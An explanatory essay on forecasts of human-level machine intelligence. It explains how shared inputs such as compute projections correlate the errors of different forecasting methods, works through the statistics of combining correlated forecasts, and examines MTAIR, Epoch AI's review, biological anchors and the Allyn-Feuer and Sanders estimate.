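# Shared Cruxes in Forecasts of Human-Level Machine Intelligence

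## What is a shared crux, and which forecasting methods does it link?

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do almost all the information-processing work that people do for a living. Forecasters use very different methods. Some compare the computing power such a machine would need with the computing power that money can buy. Others look at how long comparable technologies took to develop, extend a trend, or ask experts. No method has a proven record on this question, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that forecasters have to combine several noisy methods.

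Combining forecasting methods helps most when they would go wrong for different reasons. Often they share a source of error, because several rely on the same few uncertain claims. These include claims about the growth of computing power and general beliefs about how hard intelligence is to build.

A crux is an uncertain claim that would noticeably change someone's forecast if they changed their mind about it. For example, chip prices are a crux for someone who expects human-level machines by 2035 if chips keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and by 2050 if they stop. They may not matter to someone who thinks the obstacle is a missing idea, so whether a claim is a crux depends on the person. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the word without reference to a person, for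 "specific empirical questions for which different answers generate different timeline estimates". A shared crux is one that enters two or more forecasting methods.

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, and forecasters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A forecaster takes the inside view by modelling the specific steps that would lead to a result, and the outside view by looking instead at base rates or trends in comparable cases. For example, someone planning a new kitchen takes the inside view by adding up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling, and the outside view by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took.

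### What HLMI means

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can perform, singly or together, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people perform, or that can learn them quickly by human standards. Many sources read the H as "high-level". The definition comes from Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a 2021–22 project that mapped disagreements about advanced AI. It excludes manual work as such but is still demanding, because managers and scientists have to deal with a messy physical and social world.

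Surveys define HLMI differently from MTAIR. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, told them that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition does not exclude physical tasks, and it requires machines to do every task, whereas MTAIR requires almost all. An older survey definition, which Sarma and colleagues trace to Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires only that machines can carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

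Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave full automation of labour a 50% chance of arriving by 2116, about seventy years later than HLMI (2047), although the two sound like the same event. The survey defines full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The survey team does not know why the dates differ so much. One possible cause is that respondents to the full automation question first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Another is that some of them read the question as being about adoption anyway, a mistake the RAND review also makes when it says that full automation requires economic deployment.

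Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) stresses that some kinds of AI might transform society without human-level cognitive abilities. Conversely, an HLMI could exist inside one laboratory for a while before the economy changed. MTAIR treats HLMI as a precursor and likely cause of transformative AI.

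These differences make forecast dates harder to compare. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, counts HLMI among "abstract, poorly defined notions" and says this probably makes forecasts about it less valuable. That criticism seems fair for any single year that a survey produces. It applies less to the study of cruxes, because a slowdown in computing would delay HLMI under any of the definitions, though by different amounts.

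### Five families of method

Compute-based forecasts estimate when a large project could afford enough compute to train an HLMI. The forecaster estimates how much compute the training would take, often from a quantity in nature such as the processing a brain does between birth and adulthood, and then projects how much a large project could afford in each future year. The most influential example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which called these natural quantities biological anchors. As Sarma and colleagues point out, building such models requires people to state their assumptions, but estimates of the brain's compute differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them can move the forecast by decades.

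Other forecasters start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and work out how often or how quickly the cases succeeded. One of the two classes MTAIR uses contains ambitious scientific projects such as nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. The other contains transformations of all human work and has only two members, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People disagree about which cases belong in a class and about the year people started trying.

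Extrapolation extends a measured series until it reaches the human level. The series may be the share of work that machines have automated, test scores, or the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The research groups Epoch AI and METR collect many of these data. Extrapolations are easy to check against new observations, but they assume the trend will continue, so they cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

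Models of AI automating AI research focus on a loop in which AI takes over some research tasks, research speeds up, and the better AI that results takes over more tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 model has separate settings for how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient. It mainly estimates how quickly AI would move past the human level, but the same loop can also make HLMI arrive sooner if it starts before then.

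The last group consists of surveys, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, and individual judgment. These report what people believe without requiring a model, so the assumptions behind them are hard to see. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if only half as much of some input had been available. Of five inputs, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most. The ranking is weak evidence, because the answers were scattered and a suspicious number were exactly 0% or 100%. Still, it suggests that an unstated view about compute lies behind many of the dates experts give.

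### The MTAIR graph

MTAIR grew out of *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram published in 2019 by the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It maps the disputed claims behind different views on how to make AI systems do what their overseers intend. They thought the debate lacked an account of why people favour one argument over another, so they drew the claims as boxes and joined them with arrows, which stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications". The diagram was mostly about safety and had little about dates, though one box covered whether current machine learning would scale to general human ability.

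Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the effort to extend it. The laboratory funded the first year. Cottier joined the team, and Shah gave comments. The team published the results as a series of online posts in 2021 and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The report covers the whole debate about catastrophic risk from AI, including the timing of HLMI, loss of control, and the value of different kinds of safety research.

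The team drew the map in Analytica, a program for building decision models. Each node is a claim or a quantity. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change one's estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. Nodes are grouped into modules, and when a node matters in more than one module, the program can show an alias, which is a copy linked to the original. An alias is about the closest thing in the graph to a visible mark for a shared crux.

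Two modules supply inputs to a third, which estimates the date of HLMI in three ways. The Hardware Progression module projects how much compute a project aiming at HLMI could have each year, based on its likely budget and the price of computing. The Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence module uses arguments from evolution, the brain, machine learning, human culture and the history of AI to produce claims about, for example, how hard each further step in ability becomes.

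The most elaborate of these is an inside view that follows several pathways, including scaled-up deep learning, simulated evolution and the emulation of a brain in software. In general, a pathway succeeds once its hardware and software are both ready, and the earliest success sets the date. The team noticed two biases in this design. Choosing the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to make the forecast too early, and waiting for the last of several requirements tends to make it too late. They did not know which bias was larger and corrected neither. The team said that the first bias depends on the pathways having independent errors. The pathways in the graph are not very independent, because they use the same projection of available compute and overlapping estimates of the compute required.

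The other two methods are outside views, one based on reference classes and the other on extrapolating progress and automation. Beliefs about compute affect all three methods. Beliefs about intelligence matter mainly in the pathway model, where they affect nearly every pathway.

The program then combines the three results, using weights that are meant to reflect which forecasting methods have suited other technologies. In a simulation run, it draws one method to supply the date. Another setting can shift probability away from very early dates, on the argument that AI would already be causing more disruption if HLMI were close. That argument is weaker for anyone who expects a sudden jump in ability, since HLMI could then arrive with little notice.

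The graph does not fully cover the five families. It does not include surveys as a separate method, because the plan was for experts to supply numbers for individual nodes. It includes AI's help with AI research only as a factor that can speed up progress in hardware or algorithms on the way to HLMI.

That second gap exists because the graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The team said that it therefore handles feedback loops badly, and gave two examples: early AI might raise economic output, which would raise the budget for more AI, and spending on hardware might change the price of hardware. The omission looks more serious now than it did in 2021, because Sarma and colleagues report that in February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as "instrumental in creating itself".

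MTAIR also lacked most of its numbers. The team planned to build a qualitative map first and a quantitative model second, and in 2021 the second stage was still mostly a plan. The software could recalculate using a user's own probabilities, but the team had done little to collect probabilities from experts. Its trial method for doing so, in which people sort cards bearing AI terms into piles and explain their choices, had been tested only within the team. MTAIR therefore produced no forecast that anyone could score against events, but its claims about which estimates depend on which others can still be checked.

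### Shared inputs, shared evidence and shared errors

At the end of their account of the timeline model, the MTAIR team remarked that some disputed factors "appear in several different places", and named hardware progress and general priors on intelligence. These factors are inputs to the forecasting methods, and sharing them does not by itself mean that the methods rest on the same evidence or will be wrong together.

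Suppose two forecasters each predict tomorrow's temperature in the same town. One runs a physical simulation of the atmosphere. The other finds past days that resembled today and checks what the temperature was the day after. Both start from a shared input, this morning's reading from the airport weather station. Sharing the reading biases neither forecast if the thermometer works. But if it reads three degrees too high, the simulation might come out three degrees too warm and the record search two. The forecasters would then share an error, yet their forecasts would agree to within a degree, which would reassure a listener who didn't know they used the same station.

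Two forecasters can share evidence without sharing an input. Suppose both use the same satellite picture, one to estimate cloud cover and the other to estimate wind. They put different numbers into their methods, but both numbers come from the same picture. Even if the picture is perfectly accurate, a listener who treats the two forecasts as separate evidence counts the picture twice and ends up more confident than one picture can justify.

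The three can also fail to occur together in other ways. If two stations have thermometers from the same bad batch, forecasters who use different stations share an error even though they have no reading in common. A wrong shared input can push forecasts further apart, if one rises with the input and the other falls.

In forecasts of HLMI, the clearest shared input is the projection of compute. All three of MTAIR's methods use the same projection, and if it is too optimistic, their forecasts all tend to be too early. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an example of shared evidence. MTAIR uses it both as an argument that further gains in intelligence come easily and as an example of the systems whose test scores the pathway model extrapolates. Later releases similarly influenced people's forecasts. The 2023 survey followed the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Sarma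 and colleagues describe prediction markets moving to earlier dates after major new models. Shared errors are harder to identify in advance. Forecasters can only ask how each method's forecast would change if a given input turned out to be wrong.

Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". The methods use different procedures, but they confirm one another only to the extent that their errors have separate causes. The same review elsewhere advises against averaging forecasts as if each were an independent data point, and it describes a feedback loop between forecasts and investment. The companies that invest most in AI are often those that predict its early arrival, so their forecasts and their spending reinforce each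 other. That spending also buys chips, which increases the supply of compute that the compute-based models project.

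## What does a shared error do to a combined forecast?

Averaging several forecasts cancels part of their separate errors but leaves any error they all share. If one method puts HLMI five years too early and another puts it five years too late, their average is about right. If both are five years too early because they use the same projection of compute, the average is also five years too early.

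The gain from combining forecasts depends on how closely their errors move together, which is measured by the correlation, r. It is 0 when knowing one method's error does not help predict another's, and 1 when equally good methods always miss by the same amount in the same direction.

### How many forecasts do correlated methods amount to?

Suppose n methods each forecast the year of HLMI. On average they are neither early nor late. Their errors all have the same standard deviation s (roughly, the typical size of a miss), and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of each error is s².

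The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of that sum divided by n². The variance of the sum contains s² once for each method, which makes ns². It also contains rs² once for each ordered pair of different methods, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. Adding the two amounts and dividing by n² gives:

variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

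With independent errors this is s²/n, so more methods always help. With r = 1 it is s², however many methods there are.

Splitting each error into a shared part, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s², gives the same result. Averaging divides the private variance by n and leaves the shared variance unchanged. For three methods with s = 10 years and r = 0.7, the shared variance is 70 and the private variance is 30, so the average has a variance of 70 + 30/3 = 80 and a standard deviation of 8.9 years. If the three methods were independent, the standard deviation would be 5.8 years. With r = 0.7, even averaging a hundred methods would only reduce it to 8.4 years.

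The effective number of forecasts is the number m of independent methods whose average would be as precise as the combined forecast. Setting s²/m equal to the variance above and solving for m gives n/(1 + (n − 1)r), so the three methods in the example count as 1.25 independent ones. Adding methods raises the effective number, but for positive r it never exceeds 1/r, which here is 1.43.

| Correlation r | SD of the average of three methods, each with an SD of 10 years | Effective number of the three | Limit for any number of methods |
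|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 years | 3 | none |
| 0.3 | 7.3 years | 1.88 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 years | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 8.9 years | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 years | 1.07 | 1.11 |

The idea comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. It called the upper limits on the set's precision "remarkably low". The formula above is theirs for the case of equal correlations, as quoted in Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* Morrison and Schmittlein's *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) explained Clemen and Winkler's result geometrically and described the information added by one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

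The 0.7 is only an example. Nobody can calculate r for HLMI from past errors, because HLMI has not yet arrived. Fields with long records often show high values. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared quarterly forecasts of growth in US gross national product (GNP) from four leading econometric models. Across two versions of GNP and four forecasting horizons, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. By the formula, the four models counted as between 1.03 and 1.16 independent forecasts.

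Broomell and Budescu list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.84 to 0.97 between sports forecasters. The average correlation was lower, at 0.60, among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast the number of pages it would sell in a year. But the 0.60 is a correlation between the forecasts themselves, and the formula uses the correlation between their errors. Good forecasters give similar answers partly because they are all close to the truth.

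Forecasts of HLMI might be less correlated than those of the four GNP models, which all used the same kind of method. Armstrong writes in *Combining Forecasts* that using different data or different methods makes forecasts more independent. MTAIR's three methods differ, but they all use the same projection of compute as input data.

Ignoring the correlation leads to overconfidence. In the example with three methods, someone who assumed independence would give a 90% range of 9.5 years either side of the average. If the errors are normally distributed and r = 0.7, that range would contain the true date only about 71% of the time. It would have to extend 14.7 years either side to contain the true date 90% of the time.

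### Weighting the methods

So far every method has been equally good. Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969) is the classic treatment of methods of unequal quality. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set by its past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean-square error than either alone.

For two unbiased forecasts with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weight on the first that makes the combined error smallest is:

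(s₂² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

Suppose the first method has a standard deviation of 10 years and the second 15. If their errors are independent, the first should get 69% of the weight, and the combination has a standard deviation of 8.3 years, so the second method is well worth including. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the first should get 104% and the second minus 4%. The combined standard deviation is then 9.99 years, so the second method adds almost nothing.

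A negative weight on the second forecast makes sense when the two errors are strongly correlated and the second is usually larger. The gap between the forecasts then suggests the direction of the shared error, and the formula corrects for it by moving away from the second forecast. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of two decades of work on the subject, reports that Bates and Granger themselves considered negative weights anomalous.

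In practice the correction is unreliable. In the same example the best weight on the first method goes from 93% at r = 0.6 to 124% at r = 0.8, and few people could say with confidence which of those correlations is right. In Clemen and Winkler's 1986 study, the four models' forecasts of GNP growth for one quarter ranged from 3.3% to 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%. Weights calculated from the five preceding quarters ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%. Over the whole study, where the weights usually came from twenty quarters, a simple average had a mean-square error about 18% lower than the correlation-based combination.

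Clemen's review also reports, from larger comparisons, that it is usually better to ignore correlations when calculating weights. As Elliott (2011) notes in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, this implies that the benefit of the best weights cannot be large if errors in estimating them can wipe it out.

This advice applies to the weights, and so to the central estimate, but not to the uncertainty around it. A simple average of the four GNP models was a sensible forecast, but it provided hardly more information than one model. For HLMI, there are no past errors to estimate from, so roughly equal weights on comparable methods seem hard to improve on by calculation. The range around the average should still reflect the shared errors.

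### Which pooling rules depend on the correlation?

Forecasters of HLMI often get a probability distribution from each method instead of a single date. Pooling combines these distributions into one by a fixed rule. Only some pooling rules give a wrong result when people overlook a correlation between the methods' errors.

A linear pool multiplies each method's probability by a weight and adds the results. It treats the methods as alternatives, and each weight is the chance that its method is the right one to use. MTAIR's program does the same when it draws one method at random to supply the date. Each draw uses only one method, so the relation between its errors and the other methods' errors does not affect the result, and r does not appear in the calculation.

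A linear pool is also no more confident than the individual methods when they agree. If three methods each give HLMI an 80% chance by some year, the pooled chance is 80%. If all three produce the same distribution of dates, with a standard deviation of 10 years, the pooled standard deviation is also 10 years. When the methods' errors are independent, the pooled forecast is too cautious.

The pooled forecast still contains any error that all the methods share, though their agreement does not make it more precise. Giving two near copies of one method the weight of two separate methods can also distort the pool.

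The correlation does matter to anyone who multiplies the evidence from several methods. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 80% is 4 to 1. Suppose a forecaster starts from even odds and treats each of the three methods as independent evidence worth 4 to 1. Multiplying gives 64 to 1, or 98%. If the evidence instead follows a normal distribution with correlation r, the correct odds are 4 raised to the effective number of forecasts, not to the power of three. At r = 0.7 that number is 1.25, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1, or 85%.

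Another common rule takes the geometric average of the odds. It raises each forecast's odds to the power of that forecast's weight, with weights that add up to 1, and multiplies the results. Three forecasts of 80% then give 80%. In effect the rule counts the whole group as one forecast, so it needs no estimate of r. Some forecasters then push the pooled probability towards 0 or 1, reasoning that each member of the group knows something the others do not. How far to push it depends on how much of their evidence is separate, and therefore on the correlation r.

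Methods that share errors tend to agree more closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence for narrowing a range of dates. Two methods with independent errors of 10 years would typically disagree by about 14 years, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the typical gap would be under 8 years.

### Epoch AI's 2023 review

A 2023 Epoch AI review used both rules on real forecasts of transformative or general AI. It divided the forecasts into outputs of explicit models and overall judgments. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast, and the review averaged their ratings to get the weights.

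Besides Cotra's biological anchors, the models included Davidson's semi-informative priors, which start from a base rate for ambitious research and lower it as years pass and inputs accumulate without success. An insights-based model extrapolates the number of important discoveries. A brain emulation model estimates when it will be possible to run a detailed copy of a human brain. The phase transitions model uses the number of times the world economy doubled between past changes in how it grows.

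The judgment forecasts came from a 2022 survey of 738 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, from the platform Metaculus, from Samotsvety (a team with strong results in forecasting contests), from Cotra, and from Karnofsky.

| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | after 2100 |
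| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 8% | after 3000 |
| Brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| **Models, weighted linear average** | | **27%** | **2089** |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's own forecast | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| **Judgments, weighted geometric average of odds** | | **57%** | **2045** |

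Epoch AI chose the linear average for the models because each starts from different assumptions, and a model's weight represents the chance that its assumptions are right. It chose the geometric average for the judgments because someone giving an overall forecast has already considered several models, and the task is to combine what the forecasters know.

The gap between 2089 and 2045 comes from the forecasts themselves, since much of the probability in the outside-view models lies centuries away. The two rules don't explain it, because applying the linear rule to the judgment forecasts in the table also gives 57% by 2050.

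The review warns that its combined dates are sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". But for the models' combined probability of arrival by 2050, the weights seem to matter more, judging by the published figures. With the average weights, the linear rule applied to the table's rounded numbers gives about 29% and the geometric rule about 24%. But one staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another 0.83, and the linear rule with their individual weights gives 16% and 41%. The choice of rule probably matters more for late dates, where the models differ by centuries. For instance, a plain weighted average of the five median dates could not be earlier than 2102, even if every "after 2100" meant exactly 2100.

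Neither rule uses the correlation between forecasts, and both give little extra weight to agreement. The judgment forecasts of the chance by 2100 range from 67% to 97%, and their weighted geometric average is 88%. Someone who started from even odds and multiplied in the odds from all five forecasts as independent evidence would reach about 7,400 to 1. Treating the forecasts as independent would be hard to defend, because the forecasters clearly share evidence. Cotra derived her personal dates from an updated version of her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review.

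The assumption that the models are alternatives is not quite right either. Biological anchors relies on projected compute, and the semi-informative priors can use growth in compute as one measure of how hard people have tried. If compute grew much more slowly than expected, both forecasts could shift to later dates. The linear average would shift with them, and readers could not have learned from its width that the two forecasts shared this source of error.

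### The earliest pathway and the last requirement

Correlation also affects forecasts inside a single model. In MTAIR's pathway model, HLMI arrives when the first pathway succeeds. Suppose there are two pathways, whose dates have the same mean, the same standard deviation s and correlation r. The earlier date is the midpoint of the two minus half the gap between them. The average midpoint is the common mean. The difference between the dates has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)), and if the dates are normally distributed, the average gap is √(2/π) times that, or 2s√((1 − r)/π). The expected date of HLMI is therefore s√((1 − r)/π) earlier than the common mean.

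With s = 10 years, the first success therefore comes on average 5.6 years before the common mean if the pathways are independent, and 3.1 years before it if r = 0.7. Some shift to an earlier date is correct, because two real chances of success are better than one. But if a modeller treats the pathways as independent when both depend on the same compute, the forecast in this example is about two and a half years too early.

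If a pathway needs both hardware and software, wrongly assuming that their dates are independent makes the forecast too late rather than too early. The pathway succeeds at the later of the two dates, which on average falls 5.6 years after the common mean if the dates are independent and 3.1 years after it if they are correlated at r = 0.7.

The MTAIR team left these two opposing biases uncorrected. A simple case gives some idea of which is larger. Every pathway has two requirements, and all the dates are independent, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 years. With two pathways, the first to be completed arrives on average 1.0 year after the common mean. With three it arrives 1.3 years before the mean, and with six, the number of named pathways in MTAIR, 4.6 years before. So the early bias would probably be larger in a model like MTAIR's if the pathways were equally promising,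 but they are not, and a few weak pathways that almost never come first would add little to that bias. If all the dates had a correlation of 0.7 with one another, the 4.6 years would shrink to 2.5.

The brain emulation model in Epoch AI's review has the opposite problem. It estimates when four requirements will be met: enough computing power, a project with enough money to buy it, a good enough scan of a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. A simulation draws a date for each requirement independently and takes the latest. The review objects that the dates are probably related, since faster progress in scanning would likely speed up neuroscience.

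If the four dates had the same mean and standard deviations of 10 years, the last would come on average 10.3 years after that mean if the dates were independent, and 5.6 years after it if they had a correlation of 0.7. The real components differ, so these figures show only the direction and rough size of the effect. If the components tend to come early or late together, the model's median of 2064 is somewhat too late given its inputs. Those inputs may also be wrong. The review's staff gave the model little weight partly because its projections of compute had not held up.

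### Conditions that must all be met

Some forecasts give a single probability that several conditions will all hold by a certain year. If there are five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose all five depend on how hard intelligence is to build. It is equally likely to be easy, which gives each condition a 90% chance, or hard, which gives each a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but if they are otherwise independent, the chance that all five hold rises to about 30%.

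Multiplication still gives the right answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier successes. In this example, the first condition has a 50% chance. If it holds, the easy world is much more likely, so the second has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the last two about 90% each. The product is again 30%. The difficulty is as much psychological as mathematical, because a forecaster has to imagine a world in which surprising progress has already happened and then judge the next step.

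Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, built their forecast this way. AGI is artificial general intelligence, and they counted it as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and was already in use at scale. They multiplied ten probabilities:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
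| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electric power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The essay was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%.

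Allyn-Feuer and Sanders foresaw the objection. They conceded that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and named two mistakes that would make theirs unfair: overlooking parallel paths to the same result, and using probabilities that ignore the earlier successes. They denied making either mistake, arguing that their steps are generic and do not assume a particular algorithm, and that their probabilities are conditional. Their conditional probabilities for building chip factories and power plants are much higher than their unconditional ones. Those for avoiding derailment by regulation and war are lower, because they expect AGI to alarm governments and provoke rivals, so dependence between steps does not always raise the combined probability.

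The reply answers the simple charge that they multiplied independent probabilities, but they may still have adjusted too little for the links between steps. The unknown amount of computing an AGI needs affects both its running costs and the number of chips the world would have to make. They put the chance of low enough costs at only 16%, so if costs do turn out low enough, the computing need is probably small. By their own account, a small need would make manufacturing easy, so their 46% for the chip step looks low. Several steps also depend on when the algorithms arrive. If they arrive in the early 2030s, there is much more time to train systems, build robots and expand factories before 2043 than if they arrive in 2041.

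Correlation could account for much of the gap between Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and the judges, but not all of it. Raising the chip step to 80% brings the total only to 0.7%. An upper limit comes from treating the five technical probabilities as unconditional and supposing that any world with low enough running costs would also pass the other four steps. The technical part then has a probability of 16%. The five derailment steps multiply to 38%, so the total is about 6%, which is fifteen times the published figure but still below the judges' range. The rest of the gap must come from the probabilities, above all the 16% for running costs, or from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's demanding definition of transformative AGI. The running-cost figure depends on an estimate of how much computing the brain does and a projection of how far hardware will improve, both of which the compute-based forecasts also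 need.

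## How does one projection of compute enter several methods?

The MTAIR team calculated the compute available to an HLMI project in a given year by dividing the project's likely budget by the cost of a unit of compute. If a project can spend $1 billion on training and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, it can afford 10²⁷ FLOP. Forecasts that otherwise have little in common use these same yearly figures.

### Price and budget

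For the price of compute, the team assumed that the amount a dollar buys will keep growing exponentially until Moore's law ends, and then grow at a new rate. They used "Moore's law" loosely to mean the gains from packing more transistors onto flat silicon chips. They treated the end date and both growth rates as uncertain. Three-dimensional chips, optical computing, specialised hardware or chips designed with the help of AI might sustain the later growth. Some forecasters expect that growth to be at least as fast as before, while others expect it to be very slow.

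The later growth has to stop too, because of technical limits or because research and chip factories become too expensive. The team gave it a chance of ending each year and capped it at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit of information. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could get past that cap if anyone learns to build them.

The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project of 2021. It follows the steep recent trend in AI spending for an uncertain number of years and then grows with the world economy. If companies race to build HLMI, the budget rises to the share of GDP that technology firms spend on research and development. If a government takes on the project, it rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, similar to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The team thought budget cuts were plausible but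 left them out because they expected spending to recover before anyone reached HLMI.

A member of the team doubted that the end of Moore's law was a crux for anyone's forecast. Someone replied that some people expect growth afterward to be less than a fifth as fast, so for them a few years' difference in when it ends can matter a great deal. Suppose a project with a fixed budget can buy only a tenth of the compute it needs when Moore's law ends. If the old rate would have closed the gap in five years, the new rate would take more than twenty-five.

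### Supply against a requirement

The simplest use of the projection is to find the year when available compute reaches some required amount. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made early forecasts of this kind by comparing hardware with the number of operations a brain performs per second. Moravec predicted in 1988 that machines would reach the human level in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

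Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, known as the biological anchors report, concerns the compute needed to train a human-level machine rather than to run it. Epoch AI says the framework treats compute as "a key bottleneck to AI progress". The forecast has four steps.

Cotra began by estimating how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The human-lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's estimated compute per second by the number of seconds a person spends growing up. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by the nervous systems of all the ancestors of humans and the animals that lived alongside them. Other anchors start from a neural network size based on the human brain or genome. A larger network needs more training examples, and total compute is the number of examples times the compute per example. The compute per example depends on the effective horizon,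 which is roughly how long a system has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million. According to Epoch AI, the estimates run from 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor.

Next she weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution over the requirement, reserving 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. She then projected supply from three trends: the price of compute, the willingness to spend on it, and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress reduces the requirement, but a forecaster can equally count it as extra supply and call the total effective compute. The chance of success by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's supply.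 If 40% of the probability lies below the supply projected for 2045, the chance of success by 2045 is 40%.

The supply curve therefore converts amounts of compute into dates. An error in supply moves the date for every anchor, whereas giving one anchor too much weight leaves the dates for the others unchanged. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the forecast hardly changes if one drops every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out.

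The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough growth even an absurdly expensive method becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten answers that this is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model is useful once people grant it. The comparison with a meteor seems too generous, because chip progress could plausibly slow within the forecast period, and the higher anchors depend on it not slowing. The answer is better for the lower anchors, because a project might reach them before Moore's law ends.

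Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research made a related criticism, that Cotra's model used single values instead of distributions for quantities such as the time it takes the price of compute to halve. The spread of her dates therefore came mostly from uncertainty about how much compute is required, and it understated the uncertainty about how much will be available.

### The other pathways

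MTAIR's pathway model compares the same supply with several other requirements. Each pathway also needs something besides compute.

| Pathway | Compute requirement | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Current deep learning | Weighted mix of five anchors, reduced by algorithmic progress | Enough suitable data |
| Evolutionary search | Evolution anchor, divided by a speed-up for human engineering | A suitable simulated environment or dataset |
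| Deep learning combined with symbolic AI | Deep-learning requirement, adjusted up or down | Symbolic methods and data |
| Cognitive science | Human-lifetime anchor | An understanding of how the mind learns |
| Brain emulation | Cost of simulating a brain in enough detail | Scanning, neuroscience, legal and social acceptance |
| Brain-like hardware and software | Human-lifetime anchor | Neuroscience |

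Four of the five deep-learning anchors come from Cotra. The fifth extrapolates existing systems' scores on various tests to the human level, with progress measured in compute.

The team also included a category for methods nobody has thought of yet. They counted six methods in the 65 years since 1956, which suggests a 9% chance of a new one each year. For the chance that a new method succeeds, they considered using the average of the other pathways, perhaps with a delay of twenty years. Because that average depends on the projection of compute, the estimate for unknown methods would too.

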